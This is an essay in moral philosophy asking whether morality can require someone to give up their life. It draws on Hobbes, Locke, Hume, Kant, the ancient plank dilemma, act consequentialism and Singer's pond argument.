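# Whether Morality Can Require People to Give Up Their Lives

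## The question and the distinctions it needs

Morality often requires sacrifices, such as paying a debt, keeping an awkward promise or ruining one's clothes to pull a child out of a pond. Philosophers, lawyers and ordinary people disagree about whether it can also require someone to die. Many people say it can't, because morality no longer applies when someone must choose between their own life and the lives of others. They often add that a moral theory must be mistaken if it can oblige anyone to die for a greater good. They point to soldiers who kill on orders because their own side will otherwise shoot them, and to predators that kill to eat.

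People can mean different things by this answer. In *How far does the "My life or theirs" argument go?*, the pseudonymous Captain Homicide (2024) asked an online philosophy forum whether you may kill two or more people to save yourself, and at what number you ought to die instead. One member replied that whatever might be immoral in the abstract would be irrelevant to someone trying to stay alive. Another thought that people in that situation simply act on instinct, but also that breaching moral standards is wrong whatever the emotional justification. A third objected to the talk of what people would do. He pointed out that a very hungry person might eat unknown mushrooms, which doesn't help anyone asking whether they are good to eat.

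The complaint is fair, and it recurs in *The Lifeboat*, an essay about two shipwreck survivors who are running out of food. People slide easily from "it's either him or me" to "it might as well be me", and the essayist thinks this confuses what is necessary for survival with what is moral. The essayist also denies that violence in self-defence is ever just, which far fewer readers will accept. Courts have taken the stern view too. Lyons (2013) quotes Lord Coleridge, who gave judgment in 1884 against two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a boy for food. Coleridge held that preserving one's life is generally a duty, but that "it may be the plainest and highest duty to sacrifice it".

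### The rescue case and the threat case

Two examples help clarify the disagreement. In the rescue case, two strangers are about to die, only you can save them, and doing so will kill you. In the threat case, a gunman will kill you unless you kill an innocent person. Both follow examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, with the gunman added to make the danger concrete.

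In both cases you may die because you do what morality requires, but the duty involved is different. In the rescue case, you survive if you do nothing, and the strangers die from a danger you had no part in creating. It would therefore take a duty to help others to require your death. In the threat case, you survive only by killing, so a duty not to kill is enough. Someone can accept either duty and reject the other.

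Act consequentialism holds that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, counting everyone's good equally. If an evening at the food bank would do more good than an evening of television, then watching television is wrong. In the rescue case, a consequentialist will normally conclude that you must die, since two lives are worth more than one and it makes no difference that the one is yours. The threat case is less clear because there is one life on each side, so the answer depends on what else would follow from each death. If there were two innocent victims, you would again have to let yourself die.

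A deontological duty is one that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. If you have such a duty not to kill, you may not kill one innocent person even to save two others. This duty lets you walk away in the rescue case, because walking away is not killing. But it forbids you to shoot in the threat case, even though obeying it means you die. So anyone who rejects consequentialism because it can require people to die will find the same requirement in quite traditional moral views. A single theory can even contain both demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British philosopher W. D. Ross recognised duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and held that where none of these applies, you must do the most good you can.

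Many people would say that dying for the two strangers is heroic but not a duty. Philosophers call such an act supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. When a member of the public asked whether a person who could save someone by falling on a grenade was obliged to do it, Fricker (2006) answered that we might well think of giving one's life for another, such as one's child, as supererogatory, and that an obligation to do it was a much stronger idea. She added that basic forms of consequentialism do require the sacrifice whenever it would leave less suffering overall. On such a theory nothing is supererogatory, because the best act is always required. The complaint that a moral theory demands too much is called the demandingness objection.

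The word doesn't fit the threat case well. If there is a duty not to kill the innocent, a person who lets the gunman shoot her rather than kill an innocent person has only done her duty, however much we admire her for it.

The threat case is also easy to mistake for self-defence. Several forum members did so until Captain Homicide explained that the people to be killed were not attacking anyone. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson starts from the common conviction that morality plainly permits people to save their lives against a threat, though she warns that the matter is less simple on a closer look. That permission would cover shooting the gunman, but it doesn't obviously cover shooting the person he has told you to shoot, because she is no threat to you.

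### Four claims in one sentence

"Morality breaks down at survival" can mean at least four things. Suppose you pull the trigger in the threat case, so the stranger dies and you live.

| Claim | Was the killing wrong? | Do you deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|
| No duty applies once your life is at stake | No | No |
| Duties still apply, but you may save yourself | No | No |
| Saving yourself is wrong, but you have an excuse | Yes | No, or less than usual |
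| People will save themselves whatever morality requires | Left open | Left open |

The claim that no duty applies is the most radical. By a useful test in *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025), an act needs justification only if there is some reason not to do it. Taken strictly, then, the no-duty claim means that the stranger's life gave you no moral reason not to shoot her, and that shooting her needed no justification.

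Hume, in *Of Justice*, argued for a milder version of this thought, holding that in extreme need the strict laws of justice are "suspended" and give way to self-preservation. After a shipwreck people may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it, and nobody expects the inhabitants of a starving, besieged city to die out of respect for property. Hume's reason was that justice exists because it is useful to society, so when a society is about to perish anyway, people have nothing worse to fear from ignoring its rules. That reasoning does not apply to the threat case, because the society around you and the gunman is not about to perish and its rule against killing is as useful as ever. Hume's examples also mostly concern property, and he allowed the desperate only such means as "humanity" permits. He did think that a good man who had fallen among ruffians could consider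 only his own safety, but the people he could then disregard were the ruffians.

The permission claim looks similar because it also implies that you do nothing wrong, but Captain Homicide's question about numbers shows the difference. If no duty applies, you may kill a thousand people to save yourself as readily as one. If the duty not to kill still applies but your survival outweighs it, it makes sense to ask how many deaths would be too many. Philosophers call a permission agent-relative when it lets a person give extra weight to a cost because it falls on her or on those close to her.

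Someone who says that a duty was present but outweighed is offering a justification, a reason that makes an act right or permitted in the circumstances. A hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to avoid freezing in a storm has a justification. This example is standard in German-language law, and *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition* (Messner-Kreuzbauer 2024) surveys how that law treats emergencies. The owner may not keep the hiker out, but the hiker owes the owner compensation for the damage. This arrangement makes more sense if the owner's property rights still counted for something during the storm than if they had lapsed.

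An excuse is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was still wrong. *Excuse, justification and collapse* gives the example of a mobster who threatens to slash a witness's face unless the witness lies in court. If he lies, the lie may be excusable, because we can hold that he ought to have told the truth and still think that few of us would have managed it. German, Austrian and Swiss lawyers treat killing similarly. Messner-Kreuzbauer reports that in all three countries, a person who kills an innocent bystander to save a life commits a wrong and can at most be excused, on the ground that the danger left her too little freedom of choice.

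Under these legal systems, nobody may prevent a justified act, while an excuse only reduces consequences such as punishment. A passer-by who knocks the gun from your hand before you shoot the stranger therefore interferes with something you were entitled to do if you have a justification, but prevents a wrong if you have only an excuse.

Kant, in *The Science of Right*, took a harsher view than either. He considered a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a floating plank to save himself. Kant argued that the courts should not punish this man, because no penal law could deter him. The threat of an uncertain death sentence can't outweigh the fear of drowning now. But Kant insisted that the man is still to blame for the killing. Strictly, then, Kant does not even offer him an excuse, since an excuse would remove the blame. He accused lawyers of mistaking exemption from punishment for lawfulness,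 and thought the old maxim "necessity has no law" rests on that mistake. *Kant and the Supposed Right of Necessity* (2026) is a book about his odd conclusion that a guilty killer should go free.

The border between permission and excuse is less firm than these examples suggest. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, describes a grocer whom gangsters threaten to beat up unless he fires an employee. If the only employee he could fire is Ralph, an excellent worker whose family depends on his wages, the usual verdict is that firing him is wrong but excused. Bruno then adds Ollie, a mediocre worker from a well-off family. Firing Ollie seems permissible, although it would have been wrong without the threat. So the threat changes what the grocer may do, not only whether we should blame him.

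A defender of the usual view can reply that threats both justify and excuse, and Bruno illustrates the reply with invented numbers. Suppose the reason against firing Ralph weighs 40, the reason against firing Ollie weighs 20, and the threat weighs 30 on the other side. Firing Ollie is justified, since 30 beats 20. Firing Ralph is wrong by a margin of 10. If we fully excuse any wrong whose margin is no greater than 15, the grocer escapes blame for firing Ralph as well. Killing Ralph to avoid a beating would be far outside that range. Bruno objects that excuses now occupy only a narrow band between what is permitted and what is blameworthy, and that we may not need a band this narrow. *Excuse, justification and collapse* tries to keep the two categories apart and claims to succeed for criminal law, but doubts that anyone can do so for morality without first settling what makes acts wrong.

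That seems right, so definitions alone will not tell us how to classify the threat case. The gunman's threat is much more serious than a beating, but the reason against doing what he asks is also much stronger. To classify the killing, we also need to know how much weight morality lets you give your own life against a duty not to kill.

The remaining claim, that people will save themselves regardless, is a prediction about behaviour, and as a claim about everyone it is false. Swann and co-authors (2014) open a paper on self-sacrifice with two teachers: Fan Meizhong, who abandoned his pupils after an earthquake and said he was only really concerned about himself, and Liviu Librescu, who died saving his students during the Virginia Tech shootings of 2007. Even if everybody behaved like Fan, it would not follow that everybody acted rightly. The prediction could bear on duty only when combined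 with the widely accepted principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. One would also have to show that refusing the gunman is impossible for you, not merely terrifying or rare.

So only the no-duty claim and the permission claim imply that the survivor did nothing wrong, and an opponent of act consequentialism needs one of them. Suppose you refuse to die for the two strangers in the rescue case. An act consequentialist thinks you acted wrongly. She can also agree, consistently with her theory, that hardly anyone would have done better and that blaming you would be cruel and do no good.

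### Self-interest and the desire to live

When people talk about survival, they also conflate what is good for a person with what that person wants. Self-interest here means what makes someone's own life go better, whereas the desire to live is a state of mind. That desire usually accords with self-interest, but it can conflict with it.

What a person wants can differ from what is good for them. An old man whose remaining months hold nothing but pain and confusion may want very badly to go on living, even though staying alive does him no good by any ordinary measure. A healthy young woman with decades of friendship and rewarding work ahead of her may want to die for her country's independence, even though she would lose a great deal by dying. The difference is smaller for a philosopher who defines a person's good as getting what she wants, but he can still distinguish the two by counting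 all the desires she would have over a whole life, not just the one that is strongest today.

Arguments that sound alike give different results when applied to these two people in the rescue case. The argument that morality can't demand so large a loss protects the young woman, who has a great deal to lose, but barely protects the old man. The argument that we can't expect people to act against an overwhelming wish to stay alive protects him but doesn't apply to her. The difference between the size of a loss and the strength of a desire also matters for the word "self-sacrifice", which means knowingly accepting a large loss to oneself for the sake of something else. The young woman sacrifices herself even though she is doing what she most wants to do. If the old man gave his life for the strangers, he would be overcoming a much stronger desire to live than hers, but giving up much less.

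## The view that no one can be obliged to die

Moral rules restrict people, but people also benefit from keeping them. If you and your neighbours don't steal from or attack each other, you are all safer. Anyone who thinks that obligations depend on this kind of mutual benefit has a reason to say that they end when survival is at stake, because a dead person receives no benefit. This is a better argument than the observation that people will do whatever it takes to live, and both Thomas Hobbes and David Hume made versions of it. Hobbes tied obligation to what each person gives up for his own benefit, while Hume, a century later, tied the rules of justice to their benefit to society.

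### Hobbes's two arguments

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagines people living without a government, where nobody can rely on anyone else's restraint. Each has what he calls the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever he judges will keep him alive. Since almost anything might help, the right extends to everything, "even to one another's body". Having this right means that you have no obligation to hold back, but nobody is obliged to let you succeed, and your intended victim has the same right against you. Nobody is safe in these conditions, so Hobbes thinks it is rational for people to give up most of this liberty if others will do so too.

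Hobbes's first argument is about how much of it they can give up. It comes mostly from chapter 14, with its opening premise from chapter 21:

1. A person has an obligation only if he took it on by some act of his own, such as giving up a right.
2. Giving up a right is a voluntary act, and whoever acts voluntarily aims at some good to himself.
3. Nobody can aim at a good to himself by agreeing to let an attacker kill him.
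4. So nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who is trying to kill him.
5. So nobody can have an obligation to let an attacker kill him.

Hobbes argues that if someone signs a promise not to resist being killed, we should assume he misunderstood the words, because people give up rights in order to be safer. He thinks everybody accepts in practice that people keep the right to resist, since the authorities send armed men to take criminals to the scaffold even though the criminals consented to the law that condemns them.

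In chapter 21, part of which circulates separately as *Rights of the Individual*, Hobbes applies the argument to orders from the sovereign, the person or assembly that rules. A subject may disobey an order to kill or maim himself, to stop resisting people who attack him, or to go without food or medicine, even if a court has justly condemned him. But the sovereign does him no injustice by killing him. Hobbes thinks a subject who accepts a government tells it, in effect, "kill me if you please", which is different from promising to kill himself.

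The second argument, in chapter 27, concerns people who break the law to stay alive:

1. Breaking a law is a crime only if the law obliged the person who broke it.
2. No law can oblige a person to abandon his own preservation.
3. A person acting in terror of immediate death could obey the law only by abandoning his own preservation.
4. So the law does not oblige him, and what he does is no crime.

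Hobbes calls this person "totally excused", by which he means that the obligation itself is removed, so the act is not wrong, rather than wrong but blameless. He therefore holds the no-duty claim, at least about law. He extends it to a starving man who takes food by force or stealth because he cannot buy it or get it from charity, and to a captive who obeys the enemy because he would otherwise die. The danger has to be bodily and immediate. A man who has time to ask the state for protection commits a crime if he kills someone he expects to attack him later.

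### Problems with the bargain

Hobbes's third premise is doubtful even by his own account of motives. He lists the hope of heaven and the wish to be rid of the pain of compassion among people's reasons for making gifts. A martyr who expects heaven aims at a very large good to himself. A mother who dies in her child's place because she couldn't bear to outlive the child may also be aiming at a good to herself, or at least at avoiding misery. Hobbes partly recognises this when he says that nobody need testify against a father, wife or benefactor whose condemnation would make him miserable.

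The premise also leaves out the benefit a person gets from an agreement when he makes it, before he knows whether it will require his death. Suppose three people know that a gunman will one day pick one of them at random and order him to kill the other two or die. If they have all agreed to refuse, one person dies, and each has a one-in-three risk of being that person. If they have no agreement and each would shoot, two people die and the risk is two in three. The agreement therefore halves each person's chance of dying. The risks are the same for a pact that requires whoever can save the other two by dying to do so. So a person can aim at his own good, and specifically at his own survival, by taking on an obligation that might require his death.

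Hobbes could answer that when the day comes, the unlucky person gains nothing by keeping the agreement. But this is often true of people who have already received what they were promised in a bargain. Hobbes's own example is a prisoner of war whom the enemy releases in return for a promise of ransom. The prisoner already has his life, and he made the promise out of fear, yet Hobbes insists that he must pay.

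Hobbes needs the stronger claim that nobody could keep a promise to die. He does hold that a promise to do something known to be impossible is not a promise. In *Resisting the Scaffold*, Sheridan (2011) argues that his right to resist rests on such a claim. On her reading, people avoid death "by natural necessity" and are biologically incapable of promising not to use their liberty to preserve themselves. This explains why Hobbes treats self-preservation differently from other rights, which people may choose not to use. It also makes his conclusion depend on a theory of motivation that many readers reject. Sheridan cites the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought the weakness of Hobbes's political theory lay in its psychology, particularly the idea that all motivation is selfish.

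Hobbes's treatment of soldiers suggests that he did not consistently believe the psychology either. He makes some allowance for fear. A man called up to fight may send a capable substitute, and a timid man who runs from battle acts dishonourably but not unjustly. But a man who enlists, or takes the recruiter's money, loses the excuse of timidity and may not run without his captain's permission. When the defence of the state needs everyone who can bear arms, everyone must fight. His general rule is that no one is at liberty to refuse an order if refusing would defeat the purpose for which people set up the state.

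A defender can say that a duty to fight is only a duty to risk death. The soldier may still defend himself against the enemy, and Hobbes did think that people naturally prefer the danger of dying in a struggle to certain death without one. This distinguishes the soldier from a man ordered to submit to execution, but not very well from the rescuer in the rescue case. Hobbes puts no limit on the danger, and a soldier in a rearguard whose captain never gives him leave to go has a duty that will very probably kill him. If a man can be obliged to accept a 95 per cent chance of death for the safety of the state, it is hard to see why he could not be obliged to accept certain death for it.

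Another difficulty is the breadth of the right, which Hobbes extends to resisting wounds, chains and imprisonment, partly because a man under attack can't tell whether his attackers mean to kill him. Petrakis (2019), in *Punishment, Self-Defence, and Madness in Hobbes's Leviathan*, points out that nearly everyone breaks some law at some time. If every offender could then fight the state without limit, people without a government might not think it worth creating one. The offender would also have two contradictory wills, since he authorised the sovereign to punish him and now personally wills to resist. Petrakis proposes that Hobbes's reasons support only a right to resist death and extreme suffering. Narrowing the right in this way helps the survival claim, which needs nothing broader, but it doesn't answer the objections about soldiers and about the benefits of agreeing in advance.

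### Resisting an attacker and killing a bystander

Even if we fully accept Hobbes's first argument, it justifies shooting the gunman but not the stranger, who isn't attacking you. The ordinary permission of self-defence has the same limit.

The argument would cover someone who kills a harmless bystander to save her own life only if nobody can give up the liberty to do so. But giving up that liberty looks like one of the best bargains available, because everybody else gives it up too, and you are at least as likely to be a bystander as the person under threat, and more likely if there are usually several bystanders.

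The second argument goes further, because Hobbes excuses any breach of the law that a man commits in terror of immediate death, and he makes no exception for killing the innocent. His examples are milder than his rule (taking food, taking another man's sword, obeying a captor), but the rule as stated lets you shoot the stranger. She may also shoot you first, since your liberty to stay alive doesn't oblige her to help you do so. People who say that morality doesn't apply to them in such a situation tend to picture themselves holding the gun. If they are right, they also have no moral grounds to object when someone else is holding it.

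The second argument also depends on the first, since its crucial premise, that no law can oblige a person to abandon his own preservation, is roughly the first argument's conclusion. Hobbes's one further reason for the premise is that even if such a law were obligatory, a man would reason that he dies now if he obeys and later if he disobeys, so disobedience gains him time. The man's reasoning is correct, but it shows only that a threat of execution won't move him. Hobbes introduces it by supposing that the law does oblige, so he can't use it to show that the law doesn't.

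### Locke's condition

John Locke reached a narrower conclusion from religious premises. In section 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that people may not destroy themselves or one another because God made them, owns them, and sent them into the world on his business. He infers that everyone must preserve himself and, "when his own preservation comes not in competition," must also do as much as he can to preserve the rest of mankind.

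Under this condition, you have no duty to save the strangers in the rescue case, because your preservation competes with theirs. You still have a demanding duty to strangers, since Locke asks you to do as much as you can short of endangering yourself.

The threat case depends on how far the condition extends. Locke goes on, in the same sentence, to say that nobody may take another's life or impair what preserves it "unless it be to do justice on an offender". The more natural reading is that this ban's only exception is for offenders, though one could read the condition about competition as governing the ban too, in which case you might shoot the stranger. Locke's reasons favour the first reading. He argues that since people share one nature and one maker, nothing can authorise them to destroy each other as if they were "made for one another's uses", and killing a harmless stranger to satisfy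 a gunman is a very clear case of using her. Locke therefore gives little support to the view that all obligations end at survival, since he excuses people from dying to rescue others but probably not from dying when the alternative is to kill.

Locke's premises also have an odd consequence for heroes. If you must preserve yourself because you belong to God and may not wilfully quit your post, then dying for the strangers looks more like desertion than a generous act beyond duty. Locke may have had an answer, but people who quote his clause about competition usually want a permission to stay alive, which is not the same as a duty to do so.

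### What Hume suspends

Hume argues, without appealing to God or a contract, that justice depends entirely on its usefulness. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, he says, nobody would bother to divide goods into mine and yours. Rules of property would be equally pointless if everyone cared for strangers as much as for himself. He thinks the rules also lapse when necessities are desperately scarce, as in a shipwreck or a besieged city.

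It matters a good deal whether the ban on killing also lapses, as some of Hume's language suggests. When he says that a perishing society has nothing worse to fear, he mentions "violence" as well as injustice, and he asks whether starving people would be acting criminally if they divided the available bread equally by force. He also describes war as a suspension of justice between the two sides, and says that a civilised nation fighting enemies who observe no rules must make its actions as bloody as possible to the first aggressors.

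Hume nevertheless recognizes two sources of restraint, and only one depends on mutual usefulness. He asks us to imagine rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would owe them nothing under the rules of justice, because we would gain nothing from keeping such rules with them, but "the laws of humanity" would still bind us to treat them gently. So when he says that starving people may provide for themselves by whatever means humanity permits, he is referring to a limit that still applies when the rules of justice no longer do. It would protect a companion in a lifeboat who was too weak to defend himself.

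Most likely, then, Hume suspends more than the rules of property but permits killing only aggressors and criminals. None of his examples involves killing a harmless person to stay alive. However, he doesn't say how much hunger it would take to override considerations of humanity, if any amount could, and nothing in the section rules out that they eventually give way.

Even property rules may be more useful if they hold in emergencies. If the people of a besieged city know that ownership and rationing will lapse once food becomes desperately short, the strong have a reason to seize grain while there is still enough for everyone, and everyone else has a reason to hide it. A rationing rule that people expect to hold will keep more of them alive. The same is largely true of rules for boarding lifeboats. If rules lapse in an emergency, somebody also has to decide when it has begun, and frightened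 people are bad judges of that.

Hume himself gives grounds for this objection. He considers a rule that would give the most property to the most virtuous, and rejects it because people would never agree on who the most virtuous were. He concludes that a rule may seem best in speculation and still prove "totally pernicious and destructive" in practice. "Ignore the rules when survival requires it" may be a rule of this kind. In his examples of emergencies, people often replace one rule with another. Magistrates open private granaries, the hungry divide bread into equal shares, and armies that have stopped observing justice observe the laws of war. His theory supports having different obligations in extreme circumstances more than it supports having none.

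### Survival as the only good

Hobbes and Hume both allow that other things besides survival are good. *A Defense of Egoism*, a doctoral dissertation by Ho (2017), argues for a theory that drops this assumption, so the survival claim follows almost immediately. According to Ho, the ultimate end of every living thing is to survive, and only survival benefits a human being for its own sake. On this view, pleasure, friendship and knowledge are good only because they help a person survive. Ho also holds that self-interest is the sole standard of right action, and so arrives at a single theoretical principle of morality, "Survive".

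Ho defends the second step by imagining a daffodil that gains the ability to feel pleasure. Before it can feel anything, survival is the only thing that benefits it. Ho thinks it would be strange if its survival then stopped being good in itself and became only a means to pleasant feelings, then regained its old status when the ability disappeared. This may be right, but it would show only that survival remains *one* of the things that are good in themselves. To show that pleasure isn't another, Ho compares consciousness to digestion or photosynthesis, which matter to an animal or plant only because they sustain it. People who think a life with joy is better than an equally long life without it will not accept the comparison.

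Suicide is a harder case for Ho's theory. He accepts that a terminally ill person in constant pain may be rational to end her life. This looks like a clear counterexample, because on his theory survival is the only good, and pain is bad only as an obstacle to it. Ho replies that human beings can pursue survival only under certain conditions, including some pleasure and some relief from pain, and that judgments about what is rational must account for those limits. This might explain why she can't keep pursuing survival, but it doesn't explain why stopping would be the better choice for someone who could.

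Ho also distinguishes survival from longevity. He defines survival as a living thing's activity of sustaining itself, and says that the end is this activity, not making it last as long as possible. He thinks there is no theoretical truth about whether a living thing should live for one second or a million years. But an argument against self-sacrifice depends on death being a great loss, and if the length of a life doesn't matter in itself, it is unclear what a person who dies at forty to save two strangers has lost by the theory's own measure. If length does matter, the objection from suicide returns.

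Ho also argues from ordinary moral judgments. In his main example, a woman named Coco abandons her career and her marriage because her parents want her to work in the family restaurant, and spends the rest of her life in misery. Nearly everyone will agree that she shouldn't do this. Ho takes this to show that self-sacrifice is unattractive as such. A simpler explanation is that her sacrifice is far too great for what it achieves. Ho anticipates this, and argues that when many lives are at stake, helping becomes better for the helper too, because of the grief and shame she would otherwise feel. That is true of many kinds of help, but a rescuer who dies has, by Ho's account, given up everything, which is a greater loss than the grief and shame she avoids.

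Ho's view has severe implications for other people. He thinks that "in general, do not kill" is a sound norm because killing usually traumatises the killer and invites retaliation. If human beings could stay alive only by eating one another, he says, a norm in favour of doing so would be plausible. The victims would have no duty to submit, and he accepts that where it was right for one person to attack a group, it would be right for the group to kill her first. This is close to Hobbes's world without government, although Ho rejects the claim, often attributed to Hobbes, that people always pursue their own good.

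His theory also differs from the view of most defenders of the survival claim, who would call dying for the two strangers supererogatory. If self-interest is the only standard of right action and survival is the only good, the rescuer has normally done something *wrong*, because egoism then requires people to live and doesn't leave them free to choose to die for others.

### Two men and one plank

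Philosophers have tested these ideas on the same example for more than two thousand years. A ship sinks, leaving two men in the water with a plank that can hold only one of them. The Greek sceptic Carneades used the example in 155 BC, when he lectured in Rome for justice on one day and against it on the next. As the Christian writer Lactantius later reported the argument, a weaker man already has the plank, a stronger one could push him off, and there are no witnesses. If the stronger man is wise, he will push, since otherwise he will die. If he would rather die than lay hands on the other man, he is just but foolish. Carneades concluded that justice and good sense can conflict. He did not argue that pushing is permissible, but his conclusion raises the question of why anyone should care about justice.

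In the third book of *De officiis*, his work on duties, Cicero argues that nothing truly advantageous ever conflicts with what is right. He reports the Stoic philosopher Hecato's answers to the problem of who may take a plank after a shipwreck. A wise man may not pull the plank away from a fool who has got hold of it. The shipowner may not take it either, even though it came from his ship, just as he may not throw a passenger overboard because he owns the ship. If two wise men reach for one plank, it should go to the man whose life matters more, for his own sake or for his country's. If they are equal in this, one should give way as though they had drawn lots and he had lost.

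So Hecato's answer obliges one of the men to drown. It avoids a fight, and it doesn't let either man give his own survival special weight. But as a rule for drowning men it has a defect, since each may sincerely believe that his country needs him more. Hume found the same defect in distributing property by virtue. Drawing lots would work better, if the men could stick to the result.

Kant's shipwrecked man is in the position of Carneades's stronger man. Kant would not punish him, because a possible execution later can't outweigh certain drowning now, which is nearly Hobbes's reasoning. Even if conviction were certain, the man would gain the weeks before his execution. Hobbes and Kant agree that the law cannot frighten this man into obedience, but Hobbes concludes that he had no obligation, while Kant holds that he had one and broke it, even though the threat was useless.

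Kant has the better argument here, because a threat and an obligation are different things. If a poisoner knows for certain that no one will suspect him, no penalty will deter him, yet nobody concludes that he may poison people. It is puzzling, though, that Kant would let a guilty man go because a penalty would be useless. Elsewhere he insists that murderers must be punished because they deserve it, whether or not punishing them does any good.

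In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant explains why it is wrong to push the other man off the plank. He argues that a man has a duty to preserve his own life only if he can do so without committing a crime, while his duty not to kill someone who is doing him no harm is unconditional. When the two duties conflict, the first doesn't apply. Kant states his disagreement with Hobbes more than he resolves it, since Hobbes would ask what the drowning man received in return for an unconditional duty.

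The plank offers one possible answer, because the men's positions could easily have been reversed. Whoever reached it first would want the other to leave him alone, and neither could know beforehand which he would be. One might object that reaching the plank first is mere luck, and that "first come, first served" is the kind of property rule Hume thought shipwrecks suspend. But the man on the plank doesn't need to own it to object to being thrown into the sea. If both men had been swimming towards an empty plank, the faster could have taken it without attacking anyone.

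The same distinction limits what Kant's argument can require. The man who reached the plank first may stay on it while the other man drowns, because he isn't killing him. Kant's duty forbids taking the plank from someone else but doesn't require anyone to give it up. Only a different kind of theory could require the man on the plank to slide off if the swimmer's life would do more good than his own.

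## The view that a greater good can require your death

Act consequentialism can require the man on the plank to slide off and drown, because it gives no weight in itself to the difference between killing someone and letting him die. The reasoning is short:

1. The right act is always the one with the best outcome, and every other act is wrong.
2. An outcome is better the better everyone's lives go, and a benefit counts the same whoever receives it.
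3. Sometimes the act with the best outcome is one that will kill you.
4. So sometimes you must do the act that will kill you, and staying alive is wrong.

Shipwrecks and wars are enough to establish the third step, and the first two make no exception for very large losses. In his 1984 review essay *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan accepts that this theory sets no limit on the sacrifices morality can require, adding only that your own well-being counts too.

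### Working out the rescue case

Suppose that in the rescue case you have 40 years left to live and the two strangers have 30 years each. Suppose also that all these years would be equally good and that nobody else is affected. If you die to save the strangers, 40 years of life are lost and 60 are saved, so on this view you must die.

Real rescues may fail. If you will certainly die in the attempt but have only an even chance of saving the strangers, you give up 40 years for an expected gain of 30, so on this view you must stay alive. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain is 60*p* years, which is more than 40 only when *p* is greater than two thirds. At exactly two thirds you may do either. If you might survive the attempt, your expected loss is smaller. With an even chance of dying it is 20 years, so you must try whenever the chance of success is better than one in three.

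These calculations concern what you should do given what you know. A strict act consequentialist can add that the right act is the one that actually turns out best. On this view, if you die and the strangers drown anyway, you acted wrongly, even though you had good reasons.

Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

| Version of the rescue case | Expected gain if you try | Loss if you try | What you must do |
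|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers with 30 years each, certain success | 60 | 40 | Die |
| The same, with a 60 per cent chance of success | 36 | 40 | Live |
| One stranger with 30 years | 30 | 40 | Live |
| Two strangers with 20.5 years each | 41 | 40 | Die |
| You have two young children, each of whom would lose as much good as 12 years of life | 60 | 64 | Live |
| If you live, you will later save someone else who has 30 years left | 60 | 70 | Live |

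The strangers may also have children, and may go on to save people themselves. If you know nothing about them, you should assume that they do about as much good as other people, so having a family or a useful job exempts you only if your situation is unusual. A surgeon on her way to a remote hospital with no other surgeon may have a good case for staying alive, but most people whose lives were at stake could make up a case for themselves too. Hecato's rule for the two wise men and the plank had the same weakness.

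Whether a greater good requires your death also depends on the lives you would save. Vallentyne points out in *On the Duty of Altruism* that even a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by well-being, wouldn't require you to die for the inhabitants of a city if they would go on to torture large numbers of innocent people. A utilitarian also wouldn't require you to die for people whose remaining lives are barely worth living and together contain less good than your own remaining life.

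### When the theory forbids self-sacrifice

The third row of the table is odd for a different reason. If you give up your 40 remaining years to save a stranger who has 30, most people will call you a hero. An act consequentialist has to say that you acted wrongly, because you made the outcome ten years worse. On this view, it makes no difference that the ten years were yours and that you were willing to lose them.

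Cholbi (2020), in *Must I Benefit Myself?*, calls this the compulsory self-benefit objection and gives an example in which nobody else gains anything. Igor is a frail old man with no family and few acquaintances, who enjoys reading war histories and watching sport on television. When his building catches fire, he could leave but stays in his flat and dies from the smoke. Standard act consequentialism implies that his choice is immoral, since his good counts as much as anyone's and he gave it up for nothing. Few of us would call it immoral, though we may find it strange or sad. In a milder example, a student named Josephine gives up the last place on an ethics course to a friend who will get less out of it than she would have. The theory implies that she too acts wrongly, although most people would think her generous.

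Some consequentialists would like to avoid these verdicts. They could judge acts by the motives behind them, arguing that the motives that do the most good are mostly benevolent. Cholbi replies that this won't help Igor, because nobody else's interests are at stake, so a person with the best possible motives would have no reason not to look after himself.

Another proposal, from the philosopher Ted Sider, is that an act is obligatory only if no alternative does more good, either overall or for people other than the agent. If one act is best overall and another is best for others, you may do either. This gives the right answer about Josephine. It also works for the one-stranger version of the rescue case, where living is best overall but dying is best for the stranger, so you may sacrifice yourself. But the proposal still requires Igor to leave, because leaving is best overall and nothing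 he could do is better for others. Cholbi also objects that the proposal has no basis apart from the verdicts it was designed to produce. And it doesn't allow someone to refuse to die for two strangers, because dying is then best both overall and for others.

Act consequentialism gives your life the same weight as any other. It may therefore require you to die for two strangers, but it forbids you to die for one whose death would be a smaller loss than yours, so calling it a morality of self-denial is slightly wrong. Locke and Ho also had trouble accounting for heroism, though for quite different reasons. None of the three views leaves you free to choose whether to die for others.

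### From the pond to the plank

Supporters of this view usually argue for it by starting from much smaller sacrifices. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer described a child drowning in a pond, whom you could save at the cost of getting your clothes dirty. Nearly everyone agrees that you must save the child. Singer thought this judgment rests on a general principle, which Abal (2019) states in *¿Puede existir un deber de sacrificar la propia vida…?* as the claim that you must prevent something bad if you can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Singer used the principle to argue that well-off people must give a great deal of their money to famine relief.

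The principle doesn't clearly oblige you to die for two strangers. Your life is presumably of comparable moral importance to one stranger's life, and perhaps to two strangers' lives, depending on what "comparable" means. It is more plausible that one life isn't comparable to the lives of a whole city. Singer prefers a stronger duty to do the greatest possible good. But according to Thomas Hurka's entry on moral demands in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer recognises that the pond example can't support this duty. He would need an example in which you must obviously lose your legs to save the child, or die so that two children can live, and people agree less about such examples than about the pond.

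Most criticism of Singer has concerned the step from ponds to famines. The child is close by, you can see whom you are saving, and nobody else can help, whereas none of this is true of a donation. Hurka describes a test, which the philosopher Fiona Woollard and others have discussed, in which you pass the drowning child on your way to make a donation that will save two lives and can't be delayed. Many people think you should stop for the child, which suggests that we have a special duty to rescue people in emergencies, stronger than the general duty to do good. If that is right, it weakens Singer's argument about charity. But it doesn't distinguish the pond from the rescue case, which is also an emergency that only you can deal with and differs only in how much you lose.

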